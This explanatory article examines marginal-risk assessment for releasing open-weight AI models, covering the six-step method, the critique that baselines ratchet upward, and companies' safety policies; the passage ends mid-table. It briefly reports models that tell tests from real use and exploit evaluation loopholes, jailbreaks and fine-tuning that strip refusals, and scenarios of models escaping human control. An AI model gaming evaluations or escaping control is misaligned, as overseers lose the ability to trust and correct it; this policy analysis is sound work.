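# Objections to judging open-weight AI releases by their marginal risk, and the replies

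## What marginal-risk assessment is, and who objects to it

Marginal-risk assessment is a method for judging whether a developer should release an AI model for anyone to download. The assessor asks how much harm people could do with the model beyond what they can already do with search engines, older software and the models that companies sell as a service, and counts only that added harm against the release. Twenty-five researchers set out the method in February 2024, while the US government was preparing a report on downloadable models, and it soon became the usual frame for the debate. Researchers who would restrict some releases have since criticized all or part of the method, and defenders of open release have answered them.

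### Weights, and what a developer gives up by publishing them

An AI model turns an input, such as a question, into an output by a very long calculation. Its weights are the numbers that determine how the calculation comes out, and the developer produces them by training the model on a vast number of examples. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without asking the developer.

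A closed model is one whose weights stay with the developer. Other people use it through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send inputs and collect outputs. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Under the definition in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), the developer need not publish the training data or the code, may exclude some users (by age, for example), and may attach a licence that forbids certain uses. Several forms of restricted release fall between the two, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers, or widening access in stages and checking for problems at each one.

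Publishing a model's weights is hard to reverse because a hosting site can delete only its own copy. Meta tried to limit access to its first LLaMA model, but the weights leaked online in March 2023. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the agency that wrote the US government's report, also cites Mistral AI's release of its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls it.

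Releasing the weights also makes it harder for the developer to see how people use the model. A company that runs a closed model can notice that a customer is writing scam emails and close the account. A scammer can run an open-weight model on a home computer or a rented server, where by default the developer can't see what it is used for.

Users can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data. This takes far less money and skill than building a model from scratch. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that the computing used to train Meta's Llama 2 models cost around $6 million. A hospital can fine-tune a model on its own records without sending them to anyone. A malicious user can use fine-tuning to remove the trained refusals that stop a model from helping with crime, then share the altered copy.

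Closed models carry some risk too. Users bypass their safeguards with specially worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, and some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, which customers have used to remove them. An assessor who counts every risk of an open-weight model, including those that would exist without its release, will therefore overstate the risk that publication adds. Marginal-risk assessment is meant to correct that error.

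### The definition and the six steps

Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk to society from intentional misuse, beyond closed models or pre-existing technologies such as web search. As a subtraction:

*marginal risk = risk with the release − risk in the baseline*

The baseline is the situation with which the assessor compares the release. Total risk is all the risk from a given threat, whoever contributes to it. Suppose that voice-cloning scammers steal $100 million a year with existing tools, and would steal $103 million if a new open-weight voice model came out. The marginal risk of the release is $3 million a year, and the total risk after it is $103 million a year. Much of the dispute is over which figure people should use to judge the release.

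*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), a paper on how companies should set limits on acceptable risk, recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. It also finds marginal risk the better measure when AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattack, rather than creating a new one, such as an AI system that escapes human control.

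The method takes its shape from threat modelling, the practice by which computer-security staff work out who might attack a system and how. It has six steps, and at each one the assessor must supply something:

1. **Threat identification:** a named misuse, an account of how someone would carry it out, and a description of who that someone is, since a lone hacker and a state agency have very different means.
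2. **Existing risk:** an estimate of how much of this harm already occurs without open models.
3. **Existing defences:** a description of what already holds the harm down, from spam filters to criminal law.
4. **Evidence of marginal risk:** evidence that open models add something to the existing risk which the existing defences do not catch.
5. **Ease of defending against new risks:** a judgement of how defences will adapt, including defences that people build with open models.
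6. **Uncertainty and assumptions:** a list of what the assessor has taken for granted about technology, attackers and defenders.

Spear-phishing, the sending of fraudulent emails tailored to one victim, shows how the steps fit together. Criminals sent such emails before language models existed (step 2), and email providers and operating systems already filter them (step 3). The filters check messages whether a person or a model wrote them, so a model that writes fluent phishing emails may add little risk (step 4). But the assessor has to find out whether the model lets criminals send so many emails, or such good ones, that the filters fail.

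Two provisions in the text matter for the later dispute. In step 4, Kapoor and colleagues allow baselines other than the world as it is, including hypothetical ones. Their example compares publishing a model's weights with offering the same model through an API. In step 6, they say that forecasts of how model capabilities will improve, and of how fast the cost of running models will fall, would change the assessment. An assessor who compares a new model only with models already available for download, and considers only current capabilities, is therefore using only part of the method, though it is unclear whether assessors can be relied on to use all of it.

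### What its inventors found

Kapoor and colleagues first applied the six steps to seven published studies, one for each misuse commonly associated with open models: spear-phishing, cyberattack, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, non-consensual intimate imagery (sexual images of real people made without their agreement) and child sexual abuse material. Six of the seven studies left at least one step incomplete. The four on spear-phishing, cyberattack, disinformation and biological weapons contained no evidence on step 4, the marginal risk itself. Leaving out that evidence can mislead readers. For example, one study found that open language models can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but the same information was already on the internet.

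Kapoor and colleagues write that a study is not flawed just because it is incomplete, since it may have addressed a different question. But an incomplete study cannot show by itself whether open models raise the risk to society, so the finding that six of seven studies were incomplete is not evidence that open models are safe. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, still complain that most evaluations do not compare models systematically with such baselines.

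The same 2024 paper contains two worked analyses, and they come out in opposite directions.

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software. Long before language models, attackers had good tools for this, including fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until it breaks, and Metasploit, a free kit for testing whether a system can be broken into. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the work with open models. It was also unclear whether closed models would have stopped them, because honest security staff also look for flaws, and a company monitoring its customers would struggle to tell the two apart. Defenders could use the same models, and Google already used language models in its malware-detection service.

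The paper states that this verdict holds only if defenders continue to have better access than attackers to the best detection tools, including those built on open models, and spend the money to use them. The balance between attack and defence must also not shift dramatically as models improve.

The last condition looks shakier now than it did in February 2024. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the hacking abilities of new models. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, two closed models of April 2026 showed some of the largest jumps since testing began. The most cyber-capable open-weight model it had tested, GLM-5.2 of June 2026, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, a closed model of February 2026. Defenders with access to the best closed models still have better tools than attackers who rely on open ones, but on narrow cyber tasks the lead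 is a matter of months. The 2024 finding about cyberattack was a judgement about the models of its day and can't be assumed to hold for later ones.

The other analysis concerns digitally altered intimate images. This harm also existed before open models. People had used Photoshop for it for years, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women with cruder methods. Open models allowed users to fine-tune them to depict a particular person, and once somebody had shared the fine-tuned version, people with no skill could use it. Many of the models run on a laptop or a phone. A company with a closed image model can at least enforce rules against such use, while users of open models can easily get round such rules. Kapoor and colleagues pointed to real victims and judged the marginal risk considerable. They thought it was too late to stop the general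 models from spreading, and recommended action against the fine-tuned ones and against the distribution of the images. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review written for governments, cites several studies that also link a significant rise in such imagery, and in child sexual abuse material, to the open release of image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

So the method does not clear every model. Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations with a stake in openness, including Meta, Hugging Face, GitHub and Mozilla, yet they reported considerable harm in the one of their two cases where evidence was plentiful. But the evidence was plentiful because the harm had already happened, which is uncomfortable for the method's defenders.

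### The limits its inventors admit

Kapoor and colleagues state that the six steps are not a complete procedure for deciding whether to release a model. The steps estimate the added risk, but they don't weigh it against the added benefits or account for what society loses when a developer withholds a model. People who accept the same risk estimates could therefore disagree about whether to release a model.

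The steps also apply only to risks that somebody has thought of, because step 1 requires a named threat. The paper's scope excludes two more kinds of risk. It covers intentional misuse but not accidents, and a footnote sets aside the possibility that open models might contribute to a takeover by AI systems. If a critic's main worry is one of these, the method doesn't assess it, and that omission is easy to mistake for a finding of no risk.

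Finally, an assessor can point out that people need to cooperate, but that does not oblige them to do so. For intimate images, model developers would have to coordinate with social-media companies and with sites such as CivitAI, where users share customised image models.

### From a research paper into policy

An executive order had instructed the US Department of Commerce to report on the risks and benefits of open models, and NTIA, which is part of that department, made marginal risk the centre of the report it published in July 2024. It noted that public commenters generally agreed with the approach; they included Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and GitHub as well as civil-society groups. For the NTIA a risk counts as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

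- it is greater for open-weight models than for closed ones of the same kind;
- it is greater for these large models than for other technology, such as search engines or much smaller models;
- it is greater for future open-weight models than for those already published.

The third condition has a practical reason, which is that nobody can recall published weights, so a restriction works best on models that are not yet out. But the condition also means that every model that gets out becomes part of the standard for judging the next. The NTIA seems to have seen how this might be abused, because it added that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another equally unsafe one. In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, the NTIA concluded that the government should not restrict open weights "at this time", but should monitor the evidence and keep the option of restricting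 some classes of model later.

The two most recent editions of the international expert review also define marginal risk in much the same words. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 warns that minor marginal risks, if they keep adding up indefinitely, could lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats the warning more briefly.

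Developers of open-weight models have taken up the idea too. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, jointly developed the framework by Tse and colleagues. It calls for the most intensive testing and an outside audit if a release exceeds the best closed models, standard testing if it equals them, and lighter measures if it is well below them. The framework combines this comparison with tests of what an attacker could extract from the weights by tampering, which the 2024 paper did not require.

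### Who objects, and to what

Critics differ in how much of marginal-risk assessment they reject. David Krueger, an AI researcher who writes a newsletter called *The Real AI*, rejects the concept, at least as a basis for policy, though he grants that thinking at the margin is sometimes useful. He compares AI developers to laboratories that experiment on dangerous viruses, and argues that a laboratory running a 1% risk each month of starting a pandemic is not excused because another laboratory is equally careless. He objects to making marginal risk the accepted standard because developers who all justify their own risks by pointing to one another's will never agree that none of them should build a dangerous system.

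Some other fields do reason this way about harm to others, though Krueger doubts it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) mentions the nuclear industry and European transport regulation, where a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The paper also describes a case close to Krueger's own example. Where several laboratories already work with a virus, people in biosecurity sometimes treat the added risk of one more as fairly low, but they do so under strict regulatory oversight, and AI developers have nothing comparable. The virus comparison is therefore a stronger objection to using marginal risk without oversight than to the concept itself.

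Williams and her colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London research organisation, call marginal-risk assessment "a sensible approach". They object to one baseline, the models of a company's competitors. By October 2025, at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) had written some version of that baseline into their safety policies, explicitly or by implication. The brief is about company safeguards in general and hardly covers the publication of weights, but its reasoning also applies there, since a published model is a competitor's model that anyone can obtain.

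Others take a similar middle position. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 conference paper, separates a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a moving one that includes the riskiest models already available, and argues that the danger lies in drifting towards the moving one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts comparison with existing models as one piece of evidence but rejects it as the test for publishing new weights, because published weights cannot be withdrawn. Most published criticism likewise accepts measuring risk against a baseline but disputes which baseline to use.

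Most AI safety organisations have stayed "quietly neutral" on open-weight models, Scott Alexander reported in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in August 2026. A month earlier, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta and more than a hundred other companies had signed a letter in favour of open weights. Alexander knew of no AI safety organisation that made opposition a centrepiece of its work. A few had proposed policies that would rule out open-weight models in practice, but they treated this as a side effect. Alexander is neutral himself. He expects criminals to misuse open models and governments to react sharply once they do, so he would rather the movement not use its influence to seek a ban before then, which he thinks it could not win. His reasons are political, and they leave open whether marginal-risk assessment is a sound guide for developers deciding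 on their next release.

Critics of relying on marginal-risk assessment argue that the baseline rises with every release, and that a new model may cause harm even if a similar one is already in circulation. They also argue that publication cannot be undone, that users can strip out the safeguards, and that tests on current models reveal little about future ones.

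## How the baseline rises with each release

A developer that wants to publish a model's weights can often show, correctly, that the model adds little risk beyond that of models people can already download. Once published, the model becomes part of the baseline for the next release. The next developer can then show that a slightly more capable model also adds little risk. Every assessment may be accurate, but the total risk may still rise far above its original level.

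Critics have called this a slippery slope, risk creep and a boiling frog. "Ratchet" describes it better, because a ratchet turns only one way and nobody can recall published weights to lower the baseline. The argument assumes only that a release goes ahead if it adds little risk and that the baseline includes everything already released, so it applies even if developers are careful.

### The arithmetic of small steps

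Let R_k stand for the total risk from some threat after the k-th release, measured as expected harm per year, and let R_0 be the level before any of the releases. An assessor who uses a moving baseline sets a limit, ε, on what a single release may add, and approves release k if

*R_k − R_(k−1) ≤ ε*

R_0 does not appear in this test. Since the steps add up, n approved releases can raise the total by as much as

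*R_n − R_0 = nε*

which has no ceiling as n grows. An assessor who uses a fixed baseline instead limits the whole rise since the start to some amount T:

*R_k − R_0 ≤ T*

In an example with invented numbers, twelve models come out one after another, and each adds 0.8 to the total. The moving limit ε is 1 and the fixed limit T is 5.

| Release | Added by this release | Moving rule (ε = 1) | Rise since the start, if all go ahead | Fixed rule (T = 5) |
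|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | approve | 0.8 | approve |
| 6 | 0.8 | approve | 4.8 | approve |
| 7 | 0.8 | approve | 5.6 | stop |
| 12 | 0.8 | approve | 9.6 | stop |

Under the moving rule, all twelve releases go ahead and the total rises by 9.6. Under the fixed rule, the seventh release would bring the rise to 5.6, so the assessor stops it and the rise stays at 4.8.

The moving rule is sometimes stricter than the fixed one. If the first model had added 3, the moving rule would have stopped it and the fixed rule would have let it through. The moving rule limits each step, so it catches sudden jumps but can miss the slow accumulation that a limit on the sum would catch.

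Risk builds up faster if the limit on each release is a percentage of the current level rather than a fixed amount. If each release may raise the current risk by 5%, risk can reach about 1.8 times its starting level after twelve releases and about 11.5 times after fifty. If each release may instead add 5% of the starting level, the figures are 1.6 and 3.5. A percentage limit permits larger increases as risk grows, which is one more reason to state increases in absolute terms, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* advises.

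*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, by researchers at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily make overall risk grow exponentially. That is true if the limit lets each release raise risk by a fixed percentage. If the limit is a fixed amount per release and models come out at a steady rate, risk grows linearly, and it accelerates only if developers release more models each year. The Berkeley researchers mention growing investment and a rising number of releases, so they may have had this last case in mind.

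### One test result, two readings

The same test result can look alarming or trivial depending on the baseline. In another invented example, novices try to plan a difficult laboratory procedure. Their success rate is 10% with a search engine, 22% with the best open-weight model already available, and 24% with the new model. The new model raises success by 14 percentage points over the search engine but by 2 over the existing model.

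Chen and Alaga's 2025 conference paper, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (also cited as *Marginal Risk Relative to What?*), calls the fixed baseline "pre-AI" and the moving one "post-AI". Chen and Alaga reviewed the safety policies that developers had adopted and found that they did not consistently specify which baseline they meant. Someone who reads that a model gives "no meaningful uplift" therefore may not know whether the unstated number is like the 14 or like the 2.

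Small steps are also much harder to detect. By the usual formula for comparing two percentages, a trial needs about 110 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 10% to 24%, but about 7,000 in each to detect a rise from 22% to 24%. Few developers could recruit 14,000 novices before every release. A trial of ordinary size that compares a new model with the latest existing one will probably find no clear difference, even if there is a small one.

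The Berkeley researchers advise developers to look, at a minimum, for "substantial" increases in risk, by which they mean greater than detectable. If an assessor applies this standard to a comparison with the latest model, the size of the trial in effect sets ε, and a smaller trial makes the rule laxer. As a safeguard, the same paper suggests that developers may compare the threshold with the upper end of the confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. A small, imprecise trial has a wide interval, so under this version poor evidence counts against the release.

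A fixed baseline is workable in practice. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a harmful scenario into parts and estimates each one as it would go without large language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert review. It then estimates what the use of such models adds. Estimating what would happen without the models is better than using what happened in 2023 as the baseline. Laboratory equipment, for example, may have become cheaper since then for reasons unrelated to AI, and an assessor who compared today with 2023 would attribute the difference to the models.

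The same methodology makes an exception for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. These have no "baseline" because the threat doesn't exist without AI. An assessor who compared two models that each carry a serious chance of such an event would record only the difference between them, which might be slight.

### Who gives the warning

The Berkeley paper points out that widely available models without sufficient safeguards can already cause significant harm, which makes them a poor standard for new ones. On open weights, it adds that a developer cannot base a release on a comparison with its own previous open-weight release, which would be "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". A single developer could raise the baseline by itself this way, comparing its first model with a search engine and its tenth with its ninth.

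The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gave a similar warning in June 2025. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* describes "risk creep", in which several models each add too little risk to cross a threshold but the additions compound into a large one. The members whose safety policies it lists are the same six companies whose use of competitors' models as a baseline worries Williams and colleagues, so hostility to the industry can't explain the warning. But the Forum listed drawbacks of both moving and fixed baselines and called the choice between them an open question.

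In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) compare judging AI releases by marginal risk with the approach of older safety-critical industries, most of which judge a system against a stable baseline and a limit fixed in advance. US aviation rules, for instance, say that failures which would prevent continued safe flight should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Williams and colleagues remark that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to relax that figure because a competitor had killed more passengers. Ziosi and colleagues add that shifting baselines may let absolute risk rise undetected across the industry, and that this may be worse if companies all use different baselines. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also warn, in the second international expert review for governments, that small increases can add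 up.

All of these works state the claim conditionally, saying that small steps "can", "may" or "could" build up to an unacceptable total. They explain how this would happen, but there is much less evidence about how far it has happened.

### When the baseline jumps

A single release can also raise the baseline sharply. The Forum points out that an irresponsible developer might publish a risky model without considering the wider effect, and so shift the baseline for everyone. In the example above, three releases raise the total by 2.4. If a developer who follows no rule then publishes a model that adds 6, the total rise is 8.4. Assessors who use the moving rule compare the next model with this new level and approve it if it adds no more than 1. In Williams and colleagues' terms, this is a "race to the bottom", because the least responsible company sets the standard for the rest.

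The fixed rule handles this case badly too. The rise of 8.4 already exceeds the limit of 5, so an assessor who applies the rule literally must stop every later release, even one that adds nothing. Careful developers would then lose the right to publish harmless models because of what a reckless one did, and nobody would be safer. This is the main weakness of a fixed baseline. The Forum similarly says that a static standard could handicap developers while others proceed with weaker safeguards.

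The GAMAB principle in European transport regulation shows that a baseline can move without letting risk creep upward. It sets ε, in the notation above, at zero and compares new systems with the state of the art, whereas the post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models around. As trains get safer, the standard for the next train gets stricter. GAMAB doesn't limit the number of trains, so total harm could still grow with traffic, but no single approval weakens the standard. The ratchet comes from combining a moving baseline with a positive allowance for each step.

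A baseline could rise even before new models are released. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* asks whether a company's estimate should take into account the models it expects its competitors to release. If it did, each company might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to. Two cautious companies with mistaken expectations of each other could then both release models that neither would have released alone. The paper also leaves open whether a company's own earlier models belong in the baseline, and says that companies need to define the baseline clearly.

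### Smaller steps and more developers

Krueger, who rejects marginal risk as a policy standard, gives two arguments that total risk can rise faster than a small ε suggests. He is discussing frontier companies and risks up to human extinction, but the same arithmetic applies to published weights.

His first point is that developers can keep the same pace but take smaller steps. In the example, a model that would add 2.4 fails the moving test, but if the developer publishes two intermediate versions first, each of the three releases adds 0.8 and passes. The total increase is still 2.4, perhaps reached on the same day, so splitting makes no difference under the fixed rule. A company could do this unintentionally, just by preferring small, frequent upgrades. Krueger notes that one could instead limit how fast each developer may raise the risk, but he had not seen anybody propose it.

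The other argument is that small increases from many developers compound. Ten companies could each truthfully report raising the risk by 1% a month, while together they raise it by about 10% a month and more than triple it in a year. A single company adding 1% a month would raise it by about 13% in a year.

These figures depend on each company adding some risk of its own. If ten companies release nearly identical models, the first may add 1% and the other nine hardly anything. Krueger's readers raised this objection with him.

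### When several developers could cause the same harm

Krueger had also argued that, with three to ten developers at the frontier, the marginal risk from one of them should be between a tenth and a third of the total. He thought that if the total risk of human extinction is unacceptable, a third or a tenth of it probably is too.

A commenter replied with a counterexample. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. The first to build one decides the outcome, and has only a 10% chance of having made it safe. The probability that at least one of the three builds such a system is 99.2%, and the probability of disaster is 90% of that, or 89.28%. With two developers the probability of disaster is 86.4%, and with one it is 72%.

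The first developer adds 72 percentage points, the second adds 14.4 and the third adds 2.88, which is far less than a third of the total. The harm is overdetermined, meaning that several causes are each enough to produce it, so once two of them are in place a third changes little.

Krueger accepted the correction and wrote that his calculation was also naive in another way, because the developers use similar technology. If it turns out to be unsafe in one company's hands, it is probably unsafe in all of them, so another developer adds even less risk. But he noted that more developers mean fiercer competition, which might lead all of them to take more risks.

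The correction does not affect the ratchet formula, because R_k − R_(k−1) is defined as the rise that follows release k, with overlaps already counted. In the commenter's example, the three steps of 72, 14.4 and 2.88 add up to exactly 89.28. The mistake was to estimate one developer's risk in isolation and multiply it by the number of developers. That mistake makes little difference when the risks are small. If each of twelve releases brought an independent 1% chance of the same disaster, the combined chance would be 11.4%, compared with 12% by simple addition.

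The example also supports the moving baseline in at least one respect. The first step was the dangerous one, and a developer who honestly applied the moving baseline, with any sensible limit on single steps, would not have taken it.

Assessments made in sequence add up to the total risk, but assessments made side by side can miss nearly all of it, even if nobody makes an error. Suppose, with the same numbers, that all three developers are already at work and each asks how much the risk would fall if it alone dropped out. Each gets an answer of 2.88 points, and the three answers add up to 8.64, less than a tenth of the actual 89.28. Most of the risk appears in nobody's assessment because each developer has counted the other two as part of the baseline. The commenter made a related criticism, that a calculation of this kind ignores the possibility that the developers might agree to stop together.

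### What the ratchet needs in order to turn

Defenders of open release reply to the ratchet objection that a new model adds no risk if it is a perfect substitute for one already available, meaning that anyone who would misuse it could do the same harm just as easily with the old one. Even a thousand such releases would add no risk. Tse and colleagues likewise judge the added risk to be minimal when people can already get the same capabilities cheaply from another source. The conclusion follows for perfect substitutes, but Williams and colleagues doubt that one risky model fully replaces another in practice.

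The ratchet therefore works only if each release adds some risk, but little enough that assessors approve or overlook it. Both conditions seem plausible, but there is little direct evidence for either.

Developers mostly release new models because they are better than the old ones, so successive releases are seldom identical. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI agents in early 2026 could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The same review reports that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Many modest upgrades evidently add up to a large change in ability. Ability is only part of risk, however, and failing to rule out harm is a much weaker finding than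 measuring it. Systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-related harms remain limited, so nobody can yet plot R_k for a real threat.

There is better evidence that increments in risk go unmeasured. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026, checking each for four of the evaluation approaches they had proposed for open weights. Only one family met all four, and most met none. These findings don't show that the releases were dangerous, but developers who follow none of the four approaches are poorly placed to say how much risk their models add. Bengio and colleagues report that tests are also becoming less reliable, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

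Tse and colleagues recommend that developers re-test a model whenever something material changes, such as its training data, its tools or how they release it, instead of relying on earlier safety assessments. Re-testing would leave fewer steps unmeasured, but it would stop the ratchet only if someone also compared each new result with a fixed baseline. If the baseline moves with each release, a series of small increases in risk can pass every time, even if each one is measured accurately.

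The simple arithmetic leaves out improvements in defence, which can lower the total. Email filters improve, software companies fix flaws, and defenders use the new models too. Suppose that in the original example better defences take 0.5 off the total between one release and the next. Immediately after the twelfth release, the total has risen by 4.1 since the start, instead of 9.6. The fixed rule approves all twelve releases, and the first one it blocks is the sixteenth. The ratchet argument is strongest for threats that defenders can't adapt to quickly, and it may have little force where they can. Kapoor and colleagues ask about this in the fifth of their six steps, so their full method prompts an assessor to consider it.

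### Which decision the assessor is making

The best defence of the moving baseline is that it measures the effect of a particular release. A developer deciding whether to publish a model controls only the difference between the world with that model and the world without it. If the total risk is already too high, withholding a model that adds nothing will not lower it. The fixed baseline is used to judge whether the rise in risk since some starting point is acceptable, and other people may have caused much of that rise. On this view, the critics mistake a measure of total risk for a measure of what one decision changes.

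Williams and colleagues also argue that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than total risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little data from which to estimate their probability. This supports the general method more than it supports the moving baseline, because comparing a release with the tools of 2023, or with a world without language models, also measures a difference in risk. As the trial numbers showed, that difference can be far easier to detect than the difference from a moving baseline.

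The causal defence works well for a single developer with a single model and no influence on anyone else. It works less well for a government or industry body choosing a rule for many releases. The effect of adopting a rule is the difference between a world with all the releases it permits and a world without them, which is R_n − R_0. Asking the causal question about the rule therefore leads to the cumulative total, which is what the critics wanted to look at. Krueger makes a similar distinction when he says that he objects to the acceptance of marginal risk as a norm, not to particular people's reasons for their work.

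Defenders can still reply that no rule covers everyone. If eight of the twelve developers in the example work in countries where the rule doesn't apply, and they publish anyway, even a complete ban on the other four prevents only 3.2 of the total rise of 9.6. A government that controls most of the releases has good reason to watch the total. A small company, or a country with few developers, may be right to think that its own choice changes little, and the baseline will keep rising unless enough of them agree to judge their releases together.

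## Why a similar model already in circulation may not make a new one harmless

A new model may add risk even if it is a perfect substitute for an existing one, because total risk depends partly on how many people use the models, whether they combine them, and what goes wrong by accident. The defenders' claim that such a model adds no risk is plausible for a single criminal, who gains little from a second model that gives the same help as the first.

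Williams and colleagues examine the premise that a similar model already in circulation makes a new one harmless. They consider companies that lower their safeguards because a rival has released a comparable model with weaker ones, but much of their reasoning also applies to published weights.

### Whether criminals would treat the models as interchangeable

Williams and colleagues argue that if a company cuts its model's safeguards to the level of an equally capable rival model, the total risk of misuse stays the same only under three conditions. Bad actors, such as terrorists seeking help with a biological weapon, must know about the rival model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together.

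The brief calls the first condition "questionable". Information about a model's dangerous abilities may not be public, so a bad actor may use a famous model when a more dangerous one is available. If the famous model then loses its safeguards, the bad actor is more likely to succeed. This probably matters most for people who make little effort, such as petty fraudsters, since a state agency can be expected to look for the best tool.

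Williams and colleagues also question the second condition, although they think switching is easy in most cases. Models differ in how much computing power they need and how hard they are to build into other software. Moving from a closed model to an open-weight one can be difficult because users have to find the hardware themselves. The condition is therefore doubtful when a company relaxes the filters on its closed model because an open-weight one exists. It is more plausible between two open-weight models, unless the new one is much easier to run.

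An example with invented numbers shows how much ease of use can matter. Suppose a thousand people would run online scams with a model's help if they could. One open-weight model exists, but it needs a rented server, and only 300 of them know of it and can run it. A developer then publishes a model that does no better on any test but runs on a laptop and gets wide press coverage. If 600 of the thousand start using it, including 250 who already used the old one, the number of scammers with a capable model rises from 300 to 650. A trial comparing what one person can do with each model would show no difference.

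The brief rates the third condition lowest, as "unlikely" to hold. Two models with slightly different strengths can do more harm together than either can alone, and Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jones and others in support. One model might be better at planning a laboratory procedure and another at spotting mistakes in a photograph of the equipment. Even if their average scores were equal, a person with both would get further than a person with one. An assessor who tests the new model only on its own will miss the added risk.

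These ratings are judgements, and the brief cites a study only for the third condition. A failed condition shows only that the added risk is above zero, and that risk could be tiny. But if a condition fails, a developer can't infer from equal test scores that the new model adds no risk. The developer has to estimate who would use the model and what they would combine it with.

### Accidents and loss of control

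The argument about substitutes assumes a person who picks a model in order to do harm, but people harmed by accident are not looking for the riskiest model. Williams and colleagues mention bad health advice, help with suicide attempts, and "AI psychosis", a popular name for mental-health crises linked to chatbots. If a company drops its protections against these because a rival never had any, it exposes its own users to the dangers the rival's users already face.

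Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two chatbots have ten million users each. The first seriously harms one user in a million every year, and the second, which has stronger safeguards, harms one in ten million, for a total of eleven victims a year. If the second company relaxes its safeguards to match the first, the total rises to twenty. The company can truthfully claim that its chatbot is no more dangerous than the one already on the market, yet the number of victims has nearly doubled.

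A newly published model leaves the number of accidents unchanged if its users switch from an equally flawed model, but raises it if they had used no such model before. Williams and colleagues suggest that structural risks, which arise when AI changes the institutions and incentives around it, might also grow as risky models spread.

The premise looks weakest for loss of control. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second model with the same chance could double the risk, because the first model's escape would not prevent the second's. The risk would rise by less if the models had the same flaws, as Krueger noted of developers with similar technology. It could rise by more if several escaped systems exchanged code and strategies and so became harder to control than any one of them, a possibility that Williams and colleagues raise without data.

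### Errors in judging another developer's model

A company that wants to justify weaker safeguards by pointing to a rival has to show that the rival's model has dangerous capabilities, that it lacks equivalent safeguards, and that matching it would not meaningfully raise total risk. Williams and colleagues found no explanation in the companies' safety policies of how they would show any of this.

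Companies may easily overrate a rival's model. They struggle to assess even their own. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter "ASL-3" protections before it had determined whether the model required them. For a rival's model, a company may have to rely on press releases and technical reports, which can be incomplete or exaggerated, or based on tests that aren't comparable.

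Ordinary caution backfires when a company compares its own model with a rival's. Anthropic dealt with its doubts about Claude Opus 4 by assuming the worst and adding protection. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise describes treating a model as over the threshold when tests can't rule it out. But a company that assumes the worst about a rival's model gives itself a reason to remove safeguards, because its own release then seems to add less risk. In this comparison, the cautious assumption is that the rival's model is less capable and better protected than it seems.

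Companies may also underrate their rivals' safeguards. Rivals keep some safeguards confidential, and outsiders can't always detect them from the model's behaviour, especially if the developer applied them before release. Two companies may use different techniques that work equally well. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring even their own safeguards.

The last step depends on an undefined word. OpenAI's test is whether total risk would rise "meaningfully", and Anthropic's 2025 policy referred to a "small" increase, but neither company gave a figure, so the ε in the ratchet argument had no set value. Commercial pressure makes all these errors more dangerous, because a company that wants to save money has an incentive to believe that its own protections are strong and its rival's are weak.

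The first two problems are smaller when the other model is open-weight. A developer can download it, test it thoroughly and see how easily its safeguards can be removed. OpenAI compared its gpt-oss models with other open-weight models before releasing them in 2025. An open-weight model is a better-understood baseline than a closed one, though the developer must still decide how much added risk is too much.

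### What the companies' policies allow

For four of the six companies that use competitors' models as a baseline, Williams and colleagues describe the provisions as they stood in October 2025:

| Company | Date of policy | Comparison with other models |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Counts the capability a model adds to other available tools, including "currently available open-weights models" |
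| Meta | February 2025 | Asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario |
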